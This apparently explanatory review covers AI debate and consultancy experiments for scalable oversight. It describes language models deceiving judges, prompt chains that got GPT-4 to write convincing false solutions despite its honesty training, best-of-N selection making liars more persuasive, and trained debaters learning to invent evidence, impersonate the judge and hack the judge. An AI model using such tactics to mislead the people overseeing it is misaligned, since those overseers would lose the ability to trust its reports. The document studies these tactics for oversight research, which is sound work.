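In 2023, students from a debate team were better at lying than the best available model, but later studies suggest that people no longer have this advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either an online worker, paid for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

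The human persuaders led quiz takers to the wrong answer 35% of the time, and Claude did so 46% of the time. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, since quiz takers who worked alone got about 30% of questions wrong. Compared with that group, dishonest human persuaders lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and dishonest Claude by 15.1. As quiz takers gained practice, Claude's success rate with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level.

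A liar can also be more persuasive after telling the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In one condition, the model argued for the right answer in four conversations, and the students learned after each one that it had been correct. It then argued against a correct answer that the student was almost certain of, and changed the student's mind 67% of the time. When it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, it changed the student's mind 21% of the time. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

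The human consultants of 2023 had little opportunity to build this kind of trust, because participants couldn't see who they were dealing with until they completed a feedback form. Their judges were also better prepared than these students or the quiz takers. Those judges had verified quotations, months of practice and as many rounds as they wanted, whereas conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted little more than a minute on average. The deception rates are therefore not directly comparable.

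The human persuaders in the quiz study were not experts, so models might still have lost to professional persuaders or competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human side included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and bonuses for each conversation.

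Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by a further 4.6 points. AI also shifted policy attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

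Coaching barely made the debaters more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of them back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its unrestricted messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages in the first experiment averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

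This advantage might partly carry over to an oversight protocol. A consultant in the 2023 experiment could write 1,500 characters per turn, roughly 250 words, which is close to what the unrestricted AI used. Speed would matter less, because judges could take as long as they liked to read and think.

The larger difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies, which can't be marked right or wrong, so a persuader could succeed without saying anything false. Their results therefore don't show that AI is better than a champion debater at hiding a known fact. They do suggest that listeners are bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Verified quotations would give a judge some protection,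 but a consultant can mislead with genuine quotations, as "The Cool War" shows.

The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later. This fading would matter little in oversight, where the judge gives a verdict as soon as the session ends. A current model that was willing to lie might well deceive consultancy judges more than 40% of the time. The human debate result is harder to update for current models, because none of these AI persuaders faced an opponent who could expose what they had left out.

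## Why do language models argue poorly for wrong answers?

A language model asked to defend a wrong answer sometimes concedes outright or argues in a way that reveals the answer is wrong, which researchers call self-defeating behaviour. Training for honesty may make the model reluctant to mislead, and the wording of its prompt may add to the reluctance. Or the question may be one where nobody could argue convincingly for the wrong answer. The cause matters because a future model trained differently might lie well where current models are reluctant to, but it would still fail where no convincing argument exists.

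### False proofs and true quotations

Before settling on the QuALITY stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate on other datasets, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects) and AQuA (algebra problems). Models that couldn't build a convincing case for the wrong answer often conceded. Others introduced an error into their working to reach the assigned answer, then admitted the error.

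Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a car that drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. The 240 km take five hours, so the right answer is 48 km/h, but 50 is a tempting mistake. A debater defending 50 has to claim that the average speed is halfway between the two speeds, and a model that writes out its reasoning is likely to notice that this is false. On QuALITY, however, the dishonest debater can argue largely from true statements. In the story of the beacon, the engineer does report that the batteries are low. Long stories contain many such passages, so Khan and colleagues rarely saw self-defeating behaviour when they used the best distractor.

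They weren't surprised by the concessions on MMLU and AQuA, because the answers that people rate highly in RLHF are often correct, so the training promotes honesty. They expected "helpful-only" models to do better on these datasets. Developers train these models to follow instructions but skip the usual training to refuse some of them.

Khan and colleagues did not test this prediction. All four of the models they evaluated as debaters had gone through RLHF or Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. The role of honesty training is therefore inferred from the models' behavior, without a comparison to a model that lacked the training. The contrast between datasets is stronger evidence that the question being debated matters. But it doesn't rule out honesty training as a cause, because QuALITY both offers more material for a false case and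 lets a model mislead the judge without writing anything untrue, which honesty training may do less to discourage.

Some models argued badly because they didn't know enough about the subject. Khan and colleagues also tried debate on GPQA, a set of questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, on which GPT-4 scored less than 40%. The debaters couldn't argue persuasively, so they didn't help the judge. A helpful-only model with the same knowledge would presumably have had the same trouble.

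### What the choice of dataset leaves out

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because models will argue for its wrong answers. This is a sensible way to keep concessions from inflating judge accuracy, but it means the best-known results come from questions chosen to suit the dishonest debaters available at the time.

Khan and colleagues also filtered the questions within the dataset, keeping one only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and rated it answerable and unambiguous. A story therefore had to offer enough material for a false case while leaving careful readers in no doubt about the true answer. Many questions people might want to ask an AI system don't meet these conditions. Experts may disagree about the answer, or there may be no text to quote from.

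A judge who does well on QuALITY has learned to cope with a debater that quotes selectively, which is a different skill from finding the false step in a proof or a computer program. Debate would have looked better than it should if the researchers had kept the mathematics questions and let the models concede, and it might have looked much worse if they had found a model that could write a subtle false proof. The concessions on MMLU and AQuA are weak evidence about which tasks suit debate, and the team spent only a few weeks on other datasets, without training any models for them, before moving to QuALITY.

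### Asking a model to deceive

On the datasets where models conceded, Khan and colleagues tried changing the prompt to make them argue for the wrong answer, but it didn't work. They also advise against telling the dishonest debater that its answer is wrong and suggesting deceptive strategies, because in their experience a model with RLHF training is then more likely to give up.

They had other reasons to give both debaters the same prompt. Different instructions could create subtle differences in style that show the judge which side is lying. And anyone using debate to find an unknown answer wouldn't know which debater to give the deceptive prompt. But a shared prompt gives the dishonest debater no help with deception, so it has to work out from the story that its answer is weak and then decide what to hide.

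Other researchers have tried to get the model to cooperate without telling it which answer is wrong. The debate prompt in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tells each model to argue for its assigned answer whether or not it believes that answer, and warns that anything less than its best effort would invalidate the experiment. This presents arguing for a falsehood as a way to help the researchers, which suits a model trained to be helpful. Such an instruction may keep the model from openly conceding, but the model can still comply with a weak argument. Engels and colleagues assume that both sides in their own debates will "faithfully engage", and they list this assumption as a limitation.

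A less direct approach worked better in a small trial in 2024. On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, GPT-4 by default revealed that it was arguing for a wrong answer, even when told not to depart from the assigned answer. A series of four prompts almost eliminated the problem. GPT-4 first answered the question as well as it could. It then received the wrong answer and suggested mistakes that could have led to it. Next, it chose one of these mistakes and explained in detail how it would happen. Finally, it wrote out the full incorrect solution in the manner of a confident student. For the car journey, it could have averaged the two speeds and written a tidy solution ending in 50.

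These prompts tell GPT-4 that the answer is wrong, which Khan and colleagues would have expected to weaken its arguments. The prompts may have worked because explaining a student's mistake is an ordinary teaching task, and GPT-4 never had to present the falsehood as its own view. If so, knowing that an answer is wrong isn't enough to make a model concede, and the role it is given matters a lot.

The trial was preparation for debates with deliberately deceptive models, but it ended before any took place. A wrong solution that isn't obviously wrong may still be easy to refute. In some earlier attempts at debate on the same subject, GPT-4 as judge could always pick the right answer. The method also requires the experimenter to know which answer is wrong, so it could provide a more committed dishonest agent for a test but couldn't be part of a protocol for finding the truth.

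Models also gained little from seeing how others had won. Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 transcripts of debates with the winners marked, balanced so that honest and dishonest debaters won equally often. Eight transcripts raised its Elo rating slightly, but with 32 its rating was lower than with none. They also trained GPT-3.5 on the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. It improved but fell short of Claude 2.0. The researchers had to shorten the stories because GPT-3.5 could read only a limited amount of text at once. A more capable model might have learned more.

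### Arguing against a belief

A model that defends a wrong answer is lying only if it doesn't believe that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study that shares many authors with the later work of Carro and colleagues, tried to isolate the effect of belief. The researchers used questions with no official right answer, so that lying meant arguing for a position the model didn't hold.

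They began with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

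The four models debated one another on both sides of every question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. In one format both debaters wrote at the same time, and in the other the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying. The researchers prompted the debaters not to concede. They then calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief.

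All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and the consultancies showed the same tendency. The size of the gap varied between models. When the debaters took turns, it was fairly small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. It was much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but it did so much worse when arguing against them that its overall rating was about 100 points lower. General skill at debating therefore doesn't account for how well a model argues against its beliefs.

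The researchers concluded that their findings support the premise of debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge's own beliefs are a simpler explanation for part of the result. Within a given question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, no matter which models were debating or how they argued. The debaters also tended to resolve moral conflicts by the same rules, such as putting the law before a promise. If the judge shared their views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually defending a position the judge already accepted. The researchers agree that the judge's beliefs probably played a substantial part. Those beliefs can't explain everything, though, because all four models faced the same judge and arguing against their own beliefs hurt some much more than others.

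A second test makes it less likely that the models were writing bad arguments. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief for their relevance, clarity and use of evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people. But if these arguments were better and still lost, the judge may have been resisting the conclusion regardless of how well it was argued.

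The remaining gap may instead come from the models' training. The debaters had all been through RLHF that encouraged honesty, among other qualities, and nobody had trained them to argue for positions they rejected. Their disadvantage may reflect this lack of practice rather than a general feature of lying. The researchers cite evidence that people find deception less taxing as they practise it, and they leave open whether the pattern will persist in highly capable AI. Their experiment also did little to test refutation. When a debater argues that a student should cheat, the opponent can object on moral grounds but can't produce a quotation that proves the claim false.

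The models weren't strongly attached to their beliefs either. In another part of the study, they could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. They often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no such description. Their honesty training didn't stop them from abandoning a belief when doing so seemed likely to win. This training may restrain them less on questions of opinion than on a mathematics problem, where the model has to write something it can tell is false.

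A later result from Carro and colleagues also counts against the idea that falsehood is always harder to argue for. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a technology, had them read a debate on it, and then let them discuss their verdicts in groups of three. A copy that was alone in choosing the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in choosing the wrong one. The copies with the false belief had been given it as their own view and were not trying to deceive anyone, so honesty training was less likely to weaken their arguments.

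Carro and colleagues note that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation they offer is that the models held the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. The advantage disappeared when the groups contained different models. In mixed groups of seven, minority members with the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for those with the wrong answer.

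### Do newer models still concede?

Some language models argue poorly for wrong answers, at least until training rewards them for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. One copy of the model, the generator, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, responded to it. A weaker model then judged whether the final answer was correct. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution, so the critic gained by attacking correct solutions as well as incorrect ones.

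The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It may have made some of the early concessions out of obedience, because one version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. But by the end it was as combative under that prompt as under one that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Khan and colleagues could not stop models from conceding on subjects like mathematics by changing the prompt. Training with a reward reduced concessions where prompting had not, which suggests that models concede largely out of a habit that further training can remove. This doesn't show that the arguments that replaced the concessions were good.

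In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did this badly. It made unexplained leaps or gave a final answer that its own working didn't support, and in some solutions it mentioned that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge as well, it was vague and pedantic, and it often missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. Those concessions are harder to interpret, because the critic had been told to defend any wrong solution.

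With training, the generator learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly rather than to lie better, probably because that was an easier way to convince the judge. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but it means the experiment never produced a generator skilled at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues call their deceptive prompts a relatively mild stress test and leave to future work the study of models that have *learned* to mislead.

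Other recent experiments don't settle how well current models lie. *When does debate help a weak judge* didn't ask models to lie. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the protocol sounded more like an elaborate grading system than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Carro and colleagues did assign false statements to Claude Opus 4.5, but also required it to keep to its side's line of reasoning, so their debates don't show how it would have behaved without that rule.

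No published debate experiment seems to have used a helpful-only model as the liar, although Khan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such models would do better. Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the honest side's advantage comes from arguing for the truth and how much comes from its opponent having been trained not to lie.

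## What does best-of-N selection do to a dishonest agent?

Best-of-N selection makes a dishonest agent more persuasive by discarding its weaker arguments. The agent writes N versions of each argument, another model scores them, and only the version it rates most likely to convince the judge goes into the transcript. The agent doesn't change, so selection can only pick out lies that the agent would sometimes have told anyway. Khan and colleagues found that selection lowered judge accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate.

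### Sixteen drafts for every turn

Suppose a model has to argue, in the story of the beacon, that Ilse wanted to save power for the heating. At the start of each round, it writes several candidate arguments, with its temperature set higher than usual to make them more varied. Software removes the model's private reasoning and tags the quotations as usual. Khan and colleagues generated three times as many candidates as they needed, so that they could discard most arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Without a length limit, model judges favoured longer arguments regardless of quality.

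The preference model then scores the candidates. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which could not read the story and received almost the same prompt as the judge, except that it had to answer with a single letter, A or B. Because both debaters write at the same time, the opponent's argument for the round isn't available yet, so the researchers used a placeholder that only asserts that the opponent's answer is the best choice and the other debater is wrong. A candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to that debater's letter. The highest-scoring candidate enters the transcript. The process repeats in the next round, when the preference model can also read both sides' actual arguments from earlier rounds.

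In one example the researchers published, two candidates scored −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. The opening round has no real opposition, so a competent argument is almost certain to win, and the choice depends on small differences between probabilities near 100%.

Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of a draft, each with at most two points. The preference model scores each critique by the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the critique is helpful, and the debater rewrites its draft using the highest-scoring one. This made models more persuasive than a single unaided draft did, but less persuasive than best-of-N did. Combining the two methods also did worse than best-of-N alone for the same number of model calls.

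A critic might tell a dishonest debater to quote a line in which Ilse mentions the heating, even though the story contains no such line. After feedback like this, dishonest debaters conceded more often and were more likely to mention the critique in the argument they showed the judge. The researchers had to tell the critic to be constructive, and they had to reject any rewritten argument containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument. Best-of-N avoids these problems because the debater never receives a list of the weaknesses in its case.

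### Opposite results in debate and consultancy

To compare levels of skill, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, varying N and the amount of critique. Each debater met four opponents of similar strength. Every pair debated 291 questions and swapped sides, so each debater argued for both the right and the wrong answers. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results, then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

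Judge accuracy in these self-play debates rose with the debater's overall rating. The gap between a model's correct and incorrect ratings also widened, so the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the truth. The upward trend appeared with three judges, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The choice of model affected the ratings more than selection did. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60, making it less persuasive than Claude 2.1 with a single draft, the zero point of the scale. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 reached 79, enough to beat its single-draft version in about 61% of debates, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 reached 141. Part of the trend in accuracy therefore comes from comparing better models with worse ones, and a better model may find better evidence in the story. But accuracy also rose with persuasiveness among the best-of-N versions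 of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo alone.

In consultancy, judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Dishonest consultants gained more from selection than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers but bad at arguing for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the dishonest consultants and let the models explore deceptive approaches. An honest consultant that judges nearly always believe also has little left to gain.

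The trend line for consultancy includes an artificial point for a consultant that always persuades the judge, which gives an accuracy of 50%. That point is correct by definition and adds no evidence. The measured consultants still show that testing with a single draft had made consultancy look safer than it was, because selection alone made the same model better at lying.

### What the gains depended on

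For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness levelled off beyond N = 16. The researchers had raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 for best-of-32, and they suspect that this made the arguments too varied to improve further. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that the best of 16 drafts was already the most persuasive lie the model could produce.

In most of the experiments, the preference model that chose the debaters' arguments was the same model as the judge, so the chosen arguments were the ones that suited the judge. When Khan and colleagues instead used GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training, to choose the arguments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between its accuracy and debater skill weakened. Choosing arguments to suit this judge had therefore helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. If selection had mainly found ways to exploit the judge, using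 the same model for both roles should have lowered accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base strongly favoured one of the two answer positions, and because the researchers reused the old skill ratings instead of measuring the newly selected debaters.

The researchers ran best-of-16 debates and consultancies in three versions to find out how much verified quotations protected the judge. The judge's accuracy was highest when the agents could only quote the story, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Freely written argument therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, even when the judge also had verified quotations.

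Quotations also protect a model judge only if it takes the tags into account. With the first prompts, judges accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, relabelling a debater's genuine quotations as unverified sharply reduced its chance of winning. Selection with a preference model that takes the tags into account should discard invented quotations, and debaters that used best-of-N or critique did use more verified quotations on average. This selection doesn't train a dishonest debater, but the arguments that survive are more likely to mislead with genuine passages than with made-up ones.

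### Arguments selected by a model and judged by people

In their main test with human judges, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection as both debater and consultant. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They did not select judges for accuracy because that would have required knowing the right answers. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

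| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy means it agreed with honest consultants only eight percentage points more often than with dishonest ones. For the human judges, the difference was about 56 points. People were much better than the model at resisting a selected liar, but dishonest consultants still caused most of their mistakes. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant.

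Judges' overall accuracy in the test by Khan and colleagues was almost the same as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, which used GPT-4 as an ordinary consultant. But judges did better when the consultant was lying in the Michael experiment, and worse when it was lying in the Khan test. This large change in the liar's performance can't be attributed entirely to selection, because the model, prompts, questions and judges also differed.

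The human results are weaker evidence that selection itself improves debate. The researchers ran several smaller experiments before the main test. In the first, which used GPT-4 with no selection or critique, debate accuracy was already within the 86% to 92% range. However, the questions changed between experiments, which could have hidden a small effect of selection.

Debate accuracy fell below that range in the human test of lower-rated models, but that test doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. Its 519 judgements covered Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, so the weaker debaters also had some selection, and they were different models from the GPT-4 debaters.

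The two weaker models also produced very similar results with people, although their Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Claude was rated only 62 points below the GPT-4-Turbo debater, yet people's verdicts differed more between those two. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models are persuaded by different things. This matters for the 88% figure because GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments that the human judges read. Nobody tested a liar whose arguments had been selected to persuade people rather than a model.

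### What sixteen drafts can miss

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much selection changes a model's behaviour. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an argument, averaged over the arguments selection chooses, and its unit is the nat.

Suppose that a model's possible arguments are ranked by their score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of N drafts lands near u with a relative probability of N × u^(N−1), so it is N times as likely as before to be at the very top and much less likely to be near the bottom. The average logarithm of this ratio is

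shift = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Doubling the number of drafts to 32 adds only 0.7.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper limit, though many researchers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, a shift of 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. For arguments of a hundred words the formula is nearly exact, because a model will hardly ever write the same argument twice in 16 drafts.

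Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of N drafts can outscore a fresh single draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had a predicted win rate of only 61% against its single-draft version. The 80% limit applies to preference model scores, whereas the 61% is for debates decided by a judge. A draft can score higher without changing the judge's verdict, and if one answer wins whoever defends it, each debater wins once after they swap sides.

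Selection never makes an argument more than N times as likely as it was, so its effect on a lie depends on how often the model would have told that lie unprompted. Imagine a trick that would always fool the judge and always receive the highest score. If each draft has a probability p of containing it, the chance that at least one of N independent drafts does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per draft | Appears in 16 drafts | Appears in 48 drafts (three rounds) | Drafts needed for an even chance |
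|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99% | 7 |
| 1% | 15% | 38% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.48% | about 6,900 |

A debater using best-of-16 selection will therefore use a trick with a 1% chance per draft in about one turn out of seven, and one with a 0.01% chance in about one turn out of 600. A judge could face hundreds of such turns without seeing the rarer trick. The high accuracy would then not be evidence about whether the trick works.

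Selection is much better at removing common weaknesses. If a model concedes in 30% of its drafts, the chance that all 16 contain a concession is about four in a billion. Even if it concedes in 95% of them, at least one of the 16 will contain no concession more than half the time. Khan and colleagues found that the preference model's scores varied more among a dishonest debater's 16 candidates than among an honest one's, and they inferred that best-of-N was discarding a variety of poor arguments. Much of the benefit to a dishonest debater may therefore come from removing obvious failures. If so, selection is a good way to fix a debater that gives itself away, but it doesn't closely reproduce the behavior of one that has learned to deceive.

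Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, doesn't have the same limit. A trick that succeeds once becomes more common in later attempts, and the model can use it on new questions, whereas best-of-N starts afresh with each question. In online discussions of their paper, one member of Khan's team called best-of-N a very good approximation of reinforcement learning, while another compared it to a moderate amount of training and said that real training would apply much more pressure. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters given real training.

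### Choosing one turn at a time

Khan and colleagues' procedure also cannot plan a debate, because it selects each argument using only the transcript so far and a placeholder for the opponent's next argument. The total shift over three rounds could still be as much as 5.5 nats.

In the story of the beacon, a clever dishonest debater might weaken the honest side's best evidence by quoting Ilse's remark about Tam in the first round, before its opponent can, and giving it a harmless meaning. But the preference model rates openings without access to the story, so its ratings can't account for the opponent's later use of the remark. It will probably rate an opening that quotes only the engineer's report about the batteries as more convincing, and selection then discards the opening that would have done better by the end of the debate.

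Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how models might be trained through debate, developed a version of best-of-N that accounts for later arguments. A proposer model writes 50 solutions to a problem, a critic writes 50 attacks on each solution, and in the longest version the proposer writes 20 replies to each attack. A weaker model judges the exchanges. The researchers then work backwards to calculate how each solution would fare if both sides chose their more effective later arguments, and select a solution based on the results. A solution that seems convincing until someone attacks it would pass Khan and colleagues' placeholder test but receive a low score here.

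Looking ahead is expensive, since the full set of exchanges cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic. The main experiments covered 28 questions, made up of programming problems, puzzles with coloured grids, and computer-checkable mathematical proofs. Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was right.

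Nobody told the proposer to lie, but selection could still pick out persuasive mistakes. When the researchers selected programs for the judge's approval alone, going from one draft to the best of 20 made the programs more likely to be accepted but less likely to be correct, so weak selection was enough to produce judge hacking. On the programming problems, showing the judge a critic's attack removed this effect. On the grid puzzles, selection raised the share of correct solutions by 20 percentage points even without a critic.

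The critic's prompt forbade it to concede, so it became a dishonest agent whenever the solution was correct. Selecting its most damaging attacks barely changed the proposer's accuracy. This result doesn't show that a stronger dishonest critic is harmless, because selection also strengthened honest attacks on wrong solutions, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

One of the published attacks shows that selection can reward a critique that convinces the judge with a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network with several arms. For the simplest case with two arms, the proposer's formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. An unsuccessful critique also gave 6 and so found no error, and the judge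 gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The successful critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but although the critique was right that the formula fails, its own answer was wrong. The same selection process would favour an equally confident false calculation against a correct solution.

Arcadia Alignment describes best-of-N as a weak optimiser compared with reinforcement learning. It cites earlier work by Gao and others, which found that as a model gets better at winning approval, accuracy changes in a similar way under both methods, but reinforcement learning goes further. If this holds for debate, best-of-N could show which way training will change a dishonest agent, but not by how much. It would still fail to find a trick that works on many questions but is too rare to appear in the drafts for any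 one of them.

### Does rising accuracy mean that truth wins?

Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence that debate would produce truthful answers if both sides played as well as possible. Michael was more enthusiastic in his 2024 talk, saying that a rise in truthfulness as debaters get better at their objective is exactly what researchers want from scalable oversight. They disagree mostly about how far the trend extends beyond the debaters tested.

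Judge accuracy rose in self-play, where the honest and dishonest copies had the same amount of selection. Suppose selection raises a model's correct rating from 50 to 150 and its incorrect rating from 0 to 40. Predicted accuracy rises from 57% to 65%, even though the liar has improved. If only the liar had selection, the honest rating would be 50 and the dishonest rating 40, and accuracy would fall to 51%. The tournament included matches between unequal debaters, which contributed to the ratings, but the accuracy figures that support the main conclusion come from debates in which the honest side had as much selection as the dishonest side.

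Whether equal help is realistic depends on how the protocol is used. If developers train a single model to argue both sides, the honest copy should improve along with the dishonest one. But a model with the goal of making a false answer win could argue well for it and deliberately argue less well when assigned the true one. Choosing the best of the honest copy's drafts would partly counteract this, if some of them were good.

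The judges' mistakes can also be interpreted in more than one way. In most of them, the honest debater used evidence poorly, as the earlier analysis of errors showed. The honest debater also failed to answer its opponent properly in 26% of the mistaken debates, and the correct answer was hard to support with quotations in 26% (a debate could have several causes). Khan and colleagues concluded that better debaters could raise accuracy further. But if liars won because their opponents argued badly, the experiment did not test how well they would do with better lies against good opponents. All the debaters had also been trained in ways that encouraged honesty, and selection can only choose among arguments that the model is still reasonably likely to produce after that training.

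Longer debates don't necessarily help either. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to six rounds, a GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed about as accurate, while a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became much less accurate after the second round. The researchers took this as a sign that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as debates go on. Within the usual three rounds, however, GPT-4-Turbo, used as the preference model, rated the dishonest side's arguments less convincing in each successive round. Extra rounds may help an honest debater expose a lie, but only if the judge can follow the exchange.

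Soon after the paper appeared, a reader on an online forum objected that its abstract overstated the result by saying that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, when the experiments covered only one dataset and gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. The reader thought the team had found a case where debate works, because it had also tried other tasks without success. One of the researchers agreed that the setting was narrow, promised to add caveats, and noted that the team had tested the link between debater skill and judge accuracy only on QuALITY. The conference version's abstract names the dataset in the sentence that the reader criticised.

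The same researcher did not see debate's failures on other tasks as strong evidence against it. In those trials the judge was often as capable as the debaters and had the same information, so it could do well without them. The researcher accepted that current models might not be capable enough for debate to work without a text hidden from the judge.

The researcher also expected that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try many strange adversarial strategies. The researcher would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, since models were much more vulnerable to odd attacks than people. A person can search for such an attack deliberately and reuse it once it works, while best-of-16 would find it only if the debater happened to write it in one of its 16 drafts.

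## Does training agents to persuade make the dishonest side stronger?

Training makes models more persuasive when they argue for wrong answers, partly through tactics that best-of-N selection would rarely have found. In experiments between 2023 and 2026, trained agents learned to invent evidence, write in all capitals and impersonate the judge. How much the judge's accuracy fell depended on the judge's quality and on whether another agent argued back.

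A trick that a model uses in only one draft out of 10,000 is too rare for best-of-16 to find often. But a training run of 100 steps with 512 debates in each, a realistic size for a small research team, would produce it about five times by chance, and each time the trick succeeded, training could make it more common. If later updates doubled its odds thirteen times, the model would use it in about 45% of its arguments. Training can also reach behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown, because each update changes what the model tries next. For example, a debater that wins more often with emphatic language will start to write even more emphatic drafts.

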